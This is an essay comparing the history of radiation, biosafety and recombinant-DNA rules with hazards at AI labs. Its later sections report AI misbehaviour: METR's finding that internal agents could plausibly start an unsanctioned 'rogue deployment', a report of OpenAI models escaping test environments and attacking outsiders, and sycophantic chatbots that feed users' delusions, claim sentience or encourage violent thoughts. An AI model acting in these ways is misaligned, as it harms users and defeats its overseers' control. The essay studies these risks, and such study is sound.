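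A harder objection is that the doses were small. Workers with any recorded exposure averaged about 20 mGy over a career, less than they received from natural sources, and INWORKS did not count their medical X-rays. If these other sources are unrelated to exposure at work, they make the result less precise without biasing it, but nobody can fully verify that they are unrelated. The slope was also steeper at low doses than over the whole range, which is odd. Sicker workers leaving high-dose jobs or errors in the records could explain this. The study therefore gives good evidence against a threshold anywhere near 100 mGy and weaker evidence about doses of a few milligrays.

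### The executive order

In 2015 three petitioners asked the NRC to stop basing its rules on the linear no-threshold model (LNT). They wanted to double the worker limit to 100 mSv, raise the public limit to match and abolish ALARA, arguing that small doses are good for people. The agency refused in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence that small doses are beneficial and explained that ALARA required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose.

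On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider fixed limits instead. The order aimed to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The proposed rule that followed, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, listed global competition in energy-hungry technologies such as AI among the agency's reasons for urgency.

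The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and the nuclear weapons plants, had stopped using ALARA by July 2026 without waiting for the NRC, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

The NRC announced its own proposal on July 1, 2026, and mostly resisted the president's suggestion on LNT. It found no scientific consensus that there is a dose below which radiation does not cause cancer, and it cited a 2020 analysis that put any such threshold at 1 rem (10 mSv) or lower, a fifth of the yearly worker limit. It therefore rejected a system based only on fixed limits and kept a linear model for its rules.

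The agency then proposed to remove ALARA anyway.

### What would replace it

Under ALARA, an employer must make every reasonable effort to reduce even small doses. The proposed "graded approach to dose management" would instead set a series of fixed dose levels below the limit. As a worker's expected or actual dose passed each level, the employer would have to take stricter measures to keep the worker within the limit. Employers could do more, but they would no longer have to keep looking for reductions.

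The yearly limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public would stay. However, several changes would loosen what surrounds them:

- Employers could let a worker exceed certain annual limits if they took specified steps and kept the total within a multiyear limit. The present rules already allow planned exceptions, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers their conditions burdensome.
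- Facilities could apply for higher public limits case by case.
- People caring for patients treated with radioactive materials could volunteer for higher doses.
- Plants could release more radioactive material, since the proposal raises the dose limits for effluents, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports.

Employers could also use a cost test, of the kind the ICRP described in the 1970s, to show that further protection below 50 mSv was unreasonable. The proposal's example price, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), is $5,200 per person-rem (one rem received by one person), or $520,000 per sievert. That price is not low. A $10,000 sheet of lead that spared a department's staff a total of 0.05 Sv would avoid $26,000 worth of dose, so the test would count it as reasonable.

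The rule is not final. Comments closed on August 31, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated the next day, lists February 17, 2027 for the final version. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been ordered to finish by November 23, 2026. Until a final rule takes effect, facilities licensed by the commission must still follow ALARA.

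### The argument over "reasonable"

The industry's main complaint, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), is that "reasonable" is subjective and that regulators have imposed measures the risk does not justify. The NRC agrees, writing that ALARA had gradually turned into an expectation that plants use every existing way to reduce dose. Companies differed widely in what they would spend to avoid a given dose, and most spent far more than the agency's own guidance called for. The NRC thought another clarification would not change these habits.

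The problem is worse for a company with no plant yet. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that designers of new reactors were trying to hit "a moving target" when they decided how much shielding to install. Fixed dose levels would give them a definite standard to design to.

Nieh also said that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and would not lower the bar for safety. ABC News reports that the agency expects doses to stay far below the limits because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. The trade association says the industry will keep reducing doses. Existing plants are unlikely to change much, since their current programs would already comply.

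Opponents doubt that doses would stay low everywhere. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal, especially the new emissions standards, could raise permissible doses in some cases. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former Environmental Protection Agency staff and appointees, asked the NRC to redo the changes entirely or abandon them in its *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). McGuire, of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, wrote that the group backed the decision to keep LNT but had concerns about other parts of the proposal.

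The weakest part of the proposal is the limit of 50 mSv a year. The NRC told reporters that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, but a worker at the limit would reach 100 mSv in two years, and cancer rates among the atomic bomb survivors rise from about that dose. If radiation has no safe threshold, which the agency could not rule out, exposure below the limit still carries some risk. When the ICRP defended 50 mSv in 1977, it relied on most workers receiving far less, and it later abandoned the number. The NRC would keep the number but drop the rule that pushed doses below it.

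The expected savings are also modest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the rule would save the industry $9.53 million a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, an increase in total exposure of about 1,800 person-rem a year would cancel out those savings. That is equivalent to 18,000 workers each receiving an extra 1 mSv. The estimate excludes any benefit from building reactors sooner, which is the main reason for the change, and the agency did not quantify that benefit. Whether the rule is worth having therefore depends mostly on how much ALARA delays new reactors, but the agency's examples are about costs at existing plants.

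### Who decides and who is exposed

The physicists and doctors on the 1928 committee wrote for hospitals and laboratories like their own, and no government had to follow their advice. The NRC's commissioners, by contrast, are political appointees whose rules have the force of law, and a presidential order set the subject and deadline of this rulemaking. The people most affected are reactor maintenance crews, hospital staff who handle radioactive drugs, and families living near plants. The states regulate radiologists' X-ray machines, which are outside the NRC's authority.

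Unlike the dial painters and nurses of the 1920s, these people have a legal right to comment before the rule takes effect. They had 45 days to comment. On July 30 Senator Patty Murray asked for an extension, and Nieh (2026) replied on August 21 that the time was enough.

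## What sped the rules up and what slowed them

By about 1903 most people who worked with X-rays accepted that the rays caused their burns. The first printed rules came in 1913 and the first international dose limit in 1934, so ignorance of the cause cannot explain such a long delay. The dates also do not fit well with the idea that practitioners acted once enough of them had been hurt.

### Injuries and newspapers

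Most of the campaigners were injured practitioners. William Rollins called for protection in 1901, Heinrich Albers-Schönberg in 1903 and John Hall-Edwards in 1908, all after X-rays had damaged their hands. None of them got written rules at the time.

Deaths did not reliably lead to rules. In April 1914 a British X-ray journal reported the autopsy of Emilio Tiraboschi, a radiologist in Bergamo, Italy. He had apparently died of the same bone marrow failure as Ironside Bruce, whose death in 1921 led to a national committee. Nothing comparable followed Tiraboschi's death, perhaps partly because war broke out four months after the report.

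The press probably did much to speed up the rules. Stanley Melville, who became one of the international committee's first secretaries, recalled in 1931 that on his way home from Bruce's memorial service he had learned that a powerful newspaper meant to warn the public against X-rays. He asked at its office and found that this was true. He said radiology had come close to "a terrific onslaught by the Press". One professional journal had published an obituary of Bruce that left out the cause of death.

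Bad publicity did not always lead to rules. In 1904 the president of the Röntgen Society in London complained that newspaper articles might make people fear cancer from an ordinary X-ray. In 1910 another president proposed that the society publish a reassuring statement because he believed burns now came only from an operator's ignorance or carelessness. Reassuring the public was harder in 1921, when the man who died was an expert and his death could not be blamed on ignorance.

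Radium is a better test of public pressure, because public concern about it varied between countries. After the First World War, public concern, insurers and workers' compensation schemes pushed specialists in France, Britain and the United States to study radium protection and publish recommendations. Germany had printed the first X-ray rules, but its public showed less concern about radium, and its specialists produced no such recommendations. Germany was also poor and unstable in those years, so the comparison is only suggestive.

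### Units, rivals and cheap lead

In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Lambert attributes part of the delay to the lack of an agreed unit before 1928. Specialists had tried to find one. A German commission reported in 1907 that it could not recommend any particular method of measuring X-rays, and it disbanded in 1912. A British committee reached no conclusion in 1915. Two French specialists wrote in 1916 that the problem was too complex for any instrument to give precise and comparable readings.

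The German rules of 1913 and the British rules of 1921 did not need a unit of radiation dose, because they could specify a thickness of lead or the length of a holiday. Only a workable dose limit had to wait until the roentgen was defined.

Being able to measure radium accurately was not enough to bring about a limit on exposure to it. Radium's price rose from 8 shillings a milligram in 1903 to about £20 in 1911, and buyers wanted to know what they were getting. By 1913 laboratories in different countries could compare their radium to within a few parts per thousand, but the first limit on radium in the body did not come until 1941. Protecting the dial painters required a way to measure the radium in their bones, not just in a glass tube.

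Professional rivalry had mixed effects. Protection suffered when physicians and other X-ray users competed for control of the field. In November 1903 the main British X-ray journal dropped its non-physician editor and promised to safeguard the medical profession's interests. The Röntgen Society, whose members included physicists and engineers, started its own journal the next year. Resolutions in 1905 and 1906 reserved X-rays for doctors but did nothing to protect them from radiation.

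Rivalry helped tighten the limits when outside experts challenged the limits themselves. In July 1950 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane protested to the British panel on tolerance doses. The British then set up a panel of geneticists and eventually supported a much tighter limit on genetic grounds. By 1956 the United Nations and two national scientific bodies had their own radiation committees. The ICRP then cut its limits, partly to keep its position as the leading authority.

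Cheap protective equipment such as lead rubber spread before there were any rules, but cost also encouraged unsafe practice. The French Academy of Medicine noted in 1906 that fluoroscopy, which exposed the operator heavily, was the cheapest way to examine a patient, and that this was a major advantage for hospitals.

Cost affected how strict the rules were more clearly than when they came, since users could cheaply meet the limits proposed in 1924 and 1952. Similarly, in nuclear arms control, RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

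Injuries gave practitioners a motive, and cheap equipment gave them something to recommend. The timing of the rules, however, depended on a newspaper's threat in 1921 and on pressure from other experts in the 1950s.

### Experts without legal power

In *Strengthening International Regimes* (2024), Daniel Serwer credits the rules to an epistemic community, a group of experts whose shared knowledge gives them authority over a question. In radiation protection, this was the small international committee of 1928 and its successor, the ICRP. Serwer, a former American diplomat, began studying this history in the 1970s for a doctorate under the historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

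In Serwer's account, specialists within the group, competing professional institutions and the public all pushed the experts to tighten the rules. The experts absorbed these challenges and weighed risks against benefits cooperatively, whereas a court or a political fight would have set one side against the other. In *A new book is a joy. Hackers are not* (2024), he wrote that the entire world respects their norms although they have no legal authority, and that this has made the norms "more resilient, not less".

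The ICRP may well have been resilient because it cannot compel anyone. It can change a limit without a treaty, and governments can adopt the new limit without appearing to give way to one another. It survived 13 years without a meeting and cut its limit for workers several times afterward.

Its advice also seems to have spread early. The 1931 League of Nations survey found detailed regulations in force or in preparation in ten countries, and *Nuclear Power Reforms* suggests that the Stockholm congress of 1928 probably spurred them. The congress can be only part of the explanation, since a few countries had acted before it.

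Not every country fully follows the norms of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). The United States has kept a higher limit for workers than the ICRP recommends, and its nuclear regulator now proposes to drop ALARA, the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. The ICRP can object but has no legal power to stop it. National regulators turned the ICRP's advice into law. Rentetzi, in *The Politics of Radiation Protection*, argues that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a political and diplomatic body founded in 1957, gradually displaced the ICRP and others as the leader in the field.

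Other historians dispute the picture of neutral experts balancing risks and benefits. Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager (2025), in *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation*, write that geopolitical and industrial agendas shaped how experts judged radiation risk, usually with little or no input from the people exposed. International experts touched on uranium miners' exposure in 1952, for example, but the ICRP did not publish a report on radiation in mines until 1977. Many American miners were Navajo, and they had no seat on the committees. Serwer is better at explaining why the system lasted than whom it protected.

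In *Epistemic communities*, his latest statement of the thesis, Serwer (2026) lists AI, human genome editing and neurotechnology as possible future applications of the model.

The United Nations has a new panel on AI, a possible counterpart to the ICRP, that is supposed to report every year on the technology's risks, opportunities and impacts. United Nations University (2025) notes that people often compare it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and recommends that bodies of this kind avoid prescriptive policymaking. The ICRP was prescriptive, and its best-known product was a dose limit for workers. A panel that followed the university's advice could assemble the evidence for norms, but someone else would have to write them.

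The people who know the most about advanced AI also tend to work for the companies that build it, whereas only one of the seven members of the 1928 committee worked for an equipment maker. And the choice of comparison can be partisan. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, point out that people already use analogies for AI to justify particular plans for governing it. Anyone who wants experts to govern themselves has reason to prefer the radiation story.

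### Infections caught in the laboratory

Injuries to practitioners were not enough to produce early rules in microbiology. In 1915 the German hygienist Karl Kisskalt published a survey of about 50 typhoid infections caught in laboratories since 1885. Journals described outbreaks among laboratory staff in 1930 and 1940. In 1951 the American researchers S. Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike reported 1,275 laboratory infections and 39 deaths. By 1976 Pike's total had reached 3,921 infections and 164 deaths. The most common infection was brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock.

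Common containment levels came late. In 1974 the US Centers for Disease Control sorted microbes into four classes by danger, with stricter precautions for the more dangerous classes. The biosafety levels that laboratories now use, numbered 1 to 4, followed in 1984. In 1989 the National Academies still described the American code of practice as voluntary. No national authority regulated laboratories that worked only within one state.

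Most of these infections cause symptoms within days or weeks, so latency cannot explain this delay. They were hard to trace to the lab because they looked like diseases people also caught at home. Of 1,087 infections whose source researchers tried to identify, only 213, about a fifth, followed a known accident. For another quarter, they knew only that the person had worked with the microbe. Much of the danger came from fine droplets that nobody could see or feel.

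Poor records made the pattern harder to find. In a survey of 102 laboratories, 73 kept no written record of infections and 92 kept no record of accidents. A laboratory director might see one case every few years and treat it as bad luck. The infections also rarely spread beyond the staff and their families, so newspapers and politicians had little reason to take an interest. About 4 percent of the people in Pike's total died.

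### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA research involves joining DNA from different organisms and usually growing it in bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned an experiment with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. The work might have put the viral DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

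In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and on joining DNA from tumor viruses and other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, and the signers said the danger was only potential. Researchers appear to have kept to the pause.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume the research. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and not to do the most dangerous ones. The precautions included laboratory equipment and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research in the United States, turned the plan into guidelines in June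 1976, with four levels of physical containment.

| | X-rays | Laboratory infections | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known harm to workers | 1896 | 1880s | None known |
| Cases on record | About 170 burns by 1902 and 54 cancers by 1911 | 3,921 infections and 164 deaths by 1976 | None |
| First common rules | 1913 in Germany, 1928 internationally | 1974 hazard classes, 1984 biosafety levels | 1975, with federal guidelines in 1976 |
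| People at risk besides staff | Patients | Mainly the staff's families | Possibly anyone |

Several things could explain why biologists acted so much faster over DNA. The harm they feared could have spread from the laboratory to the public, so they had to expect political intervention if they did nothing. Lawyers at Asilomar also warned them that they could be sued if an experiment injured a laboratory worker. Only a few hundred people were doing the work, so a single letter could reach nearly all of them.

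The NIH could also withhold grants from a university that ignored the guidelines. The biologists had no legal power when they wrote their norms, much as Serwer describes, but the NIH's grant money gave the norms force almost at once. The X-ray committees had no similar funding behind their rules.

Waiting also required little sacrifice, because researchers gave up only some experiments for about seven months and no large industry depended on that work yet. A radiologist in 1903 would have had to close the practice to stop using X-rays for seven months.

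Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that self-policing by technical experts is "never enough", and the two years after Asilomar support that view. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held public hearings and halted the riskier experiments while a board of residents reviewed them. The city passed its own ordinance in 1977. Starting in 1978 the NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

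So injuries to practitioners are not enough to bring early rules, since microbiologists had thousands of them. They are not required either, because the DNA researchers had none. A danger that might reach the public and an institution able to act on it seem to matter more. Two comparisons cannot establish this firmly, especially because the DNA researchers could learn from the history of radiation and laboratory infections.

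### Six predictions

The predictions below are inferences from these cases, and none of the historians cited here proposed them. They apply to a new technology whose practitioners are the first people exposed to its dangers. Most of the predictions have at least one exception in the historical record.

1. **Visible early harms will get rules before delayed ones.** X-ray workers had rules against burns in 1913, decades before anyone designed a limit around cancer. The early harm has to be recognizable, as the laboratory infections show. Recombinant DNA is an exception, because one of the harms that researchers feared in 1974 was cancer.

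2. **People will blame early injuries on bad technique or on the victim.** X-ray users did so from the 1890s, and the president of U.S. Radium was still doing it in 1928. Sometimes they will be right, but the laboratory figures suggest that a known mistake explains only a minority of cases.

3. **The first limits will rest on thin evidence, and later ones will be tighter.** The international X-ray limit of 1934 fits both halves of this prediction, but the first half is safer than the second. The biologists of 1975 also had little evidence, but they started strict and relaxed their rules later.

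4. **A shared measure must come before a workable limit.** The roentgen came in 1928 and the first international limit in 1934. The measure has to capture the exposure that does the harm, which the radium standard of 1913 did not do for the dial painters. Rules about equipment, working hours or containment need not wait for it.

5. **Practitioners will get protection before outsiders.** Pregnant women and patients waited decades longer than X-ray workers for international advice. The exception is most likely where a danger could spread to the public quickly, as biologists feared in 1974.

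6. **A prominent death or press attention will prompt formal committees.** Bruce's death did so in 1921 and the fallout controversy did so in 1955. Publicity raises the odds without guaranteeing anything, since Clarence Dally's death in 1904 led to no committee. The prediction covers only committees, not enforceable rules.

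## Who is exposed first at AI labs, and which harms come late

AI researchers fit the six predictions in at least one respect, because they work with new models for weeks or months before customers can, much as tube makers handled X-ray tubes before hospitals bought them. It is less clear whether the models harm the researchers. Labs have no obvious equivalent of Frei's blistered hand, and staff worry about harms that people judge badly in themselves, such as fading skills.

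### Using a model before its release

Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organization, defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organization that developed it. Staff have to test a model before release, but they also use new models for their ordinary work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities for attacking computer systems. Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had access to it for at least six weeks before the company announced it. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition and that it did not plan to release for months, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

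Much of the AI that staff use is in the form of agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of actions on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic (2025) analyzed 200,000 transcripts of its employees' sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. Between February and August 2025, in the average session, the longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. These figures are more than a year old, and the models have improved since.

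Agents need access to a lab's code and computers to be useful there, so any misbehavior is likely to happen inside the lab first. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine their strongest internal models and how the companies monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. The companies could have withdrawn silently at any point, and METR chose not to press some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend, so its assessment may lean slightly in the companies' favor.

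Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI models escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. Rollins's colleagues had ignored him in much the same way, but he had burned his own hand, whereas the OpenAI models harmed outsiders.

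Testers also use persuasive models early. In 2024 OpenAI let outside testers try a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT before the public had it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that the testers thanked the chatbot more often than before and that some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. The effect was mild, but the new voice led OpenAI to begin its first study of how the chatbot affected people's emotional well-being.

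### Judging one's own speed

Several X-ray operators thought they were insensitive to the rays because they felt fine. Programmers may be no better at judging what AI does to their work. For the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they had defined the tasks before the flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

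The researchers measured the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. Before starting, the developers expected an *S* of −24 percent. Afterward they estimated −20 percent. The measured value was +19 percent. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, and the developers believed it had taken 80. Outside experts did worse, since economists had forecast a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

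The study was small, and plausible values for the slowdown ranged from 2 to 39 percent. The developers also knew their projects very well, which left less for an AI assistant to add. One of them wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had held back important or daunting tasks because he might have been randomly assigned to do them without AI. This could have hidden some of AI's benefit.

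METR began a larger study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI now saved time, by 18 percent among the 10 developers who had returned from the first study and 4 percent among the 47 new ones. The margins of error for both estimates included no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers refused to join a study that made them do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who joined said they were leaving out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people.

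The slowdown found in 2025 is therefore out of date. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant here, though the evidence for it comes from only 16 people. The follow-up also ran short of unexposed people, the same problem that had led the National Cancer Institute to compare radiologists with psychiatrists, but it arose much faster among programmers. METR has considered shorter experiments with better pay, and in May it published a survey instead. METR (2026) warned that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately, a problem the 2025 experiment had avoided.

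### Skills that fade

A loss of skill would take longer to notice than a loss of speed. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier, and said it made them 50 percent more productive. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, so they spent much of their time checking what Claude produced. Several worried that they were losing practice in writing and debugging code. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", since people need coding skills to check Claude's work but may lose those skills by relying on it.

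One engineer worried less about losing skills than about no longer being able to use AI safely. Others were relaxed, including one who said their skills were definitely declining but could come back if needed. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to respond, so the survey cannot show how common either attitude was. Some engineers deliberately solved problems without Claude to maintain their skills, but nobody expected colleagues to do the same, so this was closer to a radiologist choosing to wear gloves than to a hazard norm.

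Better evidence on skill comes from an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in 2026 and summarized in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). They had 52 software developers learn something new and randomly chose which of them could use AI. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and scored 17 percent lower on a later test without AI. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so if scores followed a bell curve, the typical developer who learned without AI outscored roughly three in four of those who used it. The lowest scores came from people who handed the work over to the AI, but they chose to work that way, and weaker learners may have been more likely to do so.

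Other experiments had mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available only in the second. From the first phase to the third, scores rose by 1.95 points for people without AI and by 1.32 for people who could get AI help cheaply, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found the opposite effect in students. One study session without AI raised test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller advantage remained a week later. The students who had AI did not think they knew more than the others, so they too misjudged its effect on them, in this case by missing a benefit.

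The most likely way to reconcile these results is that AI helps people learn when it explains and hurts when it does the work for them. Ordinary records won't settle whether this is right. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap is weak evidence of AI's effect on learning.

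These experiments were all short and tested people learning something new. Anthropic's engineers were worried about what years of delegation would do to experts. Nobody has used these tools long enough to find out, and Hesse had the same problem with X-ray cancers in 1911.

### Reading other people's worst moments

Some of the heaviest exposure falls on people who read disturbing text for a living. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya, employed by an outsourcing company, had labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and suicide so that OpenAI could train a filter. They earned less than $2 an hour after tax. Much like the temporary staff who handled radium under the 1928 advice, they did work the company needed but had no part in deciding how it was done.

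AI companies still need such readers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked documents, reports that people read users' ChatGPT prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. One former member felt that she had been reading people's diaries for a living. These reports show that readers are exposed, but don't give a rate of injury. Measuring that rate would take the kind of follow-up that researchers gave radiologists, and contract workers who often change jobs would be hard to trace.

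### Delusion and dependence

In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began to receive emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. At the end of April the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted that it had not caught, before launch, the update's tendency to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. A model's tendency to agree with and please users is called sycophancy.

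That same March, OpenAI and researchers at MIT published the study that the humanlike voice had prompted. They analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The voice made no difference. The people who used the chatbot most had the worst emotional and social outcomes on average, although lonely people may use it more. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting users to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe cases. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the same story, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation at the time and did not yet search conversations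 for signs of distress.

These events support prediction 1, that visible early harms get rules before delayed ones. Anyone could see the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. The effect of heavy use appeared only in a month's averages, and the remedy was delayed. Skill loss at Anthropic had led only to personal habits and plans for more discussion. But the companies' safety frameworks are evidence against the prediction, because they largely address disasters that have not happened.

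OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of users who showed signs of trouble in a given week. The last column below converts these shares into numbers of people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
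| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

These figures are rough. OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods improved, and that a test for a rare condition may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged 5 healthy users in every 10,000, they would make up most of the 7 in 10,000 it counted as showing possible psychosis or mania. The figures also include people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, so they measure how many distressed people use the chatbot rather than how many it has harmed.

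OpenAI said in the same announcement that a new version of GPT-5, which it had developed with help from more than 170 clinicians, gave undesired answers in such conversations 65 to 80 percent less often. On hard test conversations about mental health, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27 to 92 percent. Clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. In a 2026 update, OpenAI reported further gains with GPT-5.5 Instant, of 52 percent in cases involving harm to others and 39 percent in those involving suicide and self-harm. These figures describe how the model answers and do not replace the 2025 estimates of how many users are in trouble.

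Therapists see some of these users. In a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association, 36 percent of psychologists said that patients were becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15 percent said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. More than 1,200 psychologists took part, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. A psychologist with only one such patient could answer yes, so the share of patients affected must be much smaller than these percentages.

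### The chatbot or the user

Disputes over X-ray burns were about whether the rays were dangerous or the victims were unusually sensitive. Psychiatrists and computer scientists now have a similar disagreement about delusions.

The most detailed evidence on the chatbots comes from chat logs. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21 percent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. But because the study included only people who reported harm, and had no logs from people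 who chatted as much and stayed well, it can't show whether these chatbots were more sycophantic than usual.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a user needs to be vulnerable at all. They simulated a perfectly rational person who starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the following happens:

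1. The person voices an opinion, choosing each side as often as her current confidence in it warrants.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it.
4. She updates her confidence, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

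Each reply multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 1.5 (60 percent divided by 40). To become 99 percent sure of the false claim, she needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes 12 more replies for it than against it (1.5 to the 12th power is about 130). An impartial chatbot almost never leads her there, because most of the facts point the other way. If the chatbot is sycophantic and she happens to lean toward the false claim, she voices it more often and gets more support for it. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated people became nearly certain of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Even with one sycophantic reply in ten, the rate was clearly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to true facts, or warning the person that it might be sycophantic, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

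The simulation shows that a rational person can become deluded. It cannot show how often this happens to real people, who also hear from friends, newspapers and doctors. The researchers cite an estimate that leading models answered sycophantically 50 to 70 percent of the time. If that were enough to delude an average user, cases would be far more common than reported, so something about the person, or how long and how exclusively they use the chatbot, must matter a great deal.

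Medical records suggest that a person's existing vulnerability plays a part in chatbot-related psychosis. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University's medical center between December 2022 and April 2026. The search found 28 people whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. In 18 cases the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms, and in only 3 did it seem to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. Of the 28, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. However, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among psychotic patients who had used chatbots without harm. Chatbots may be most dangerous at that stage, or people in early psychosis may be more likely to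 turn to them.

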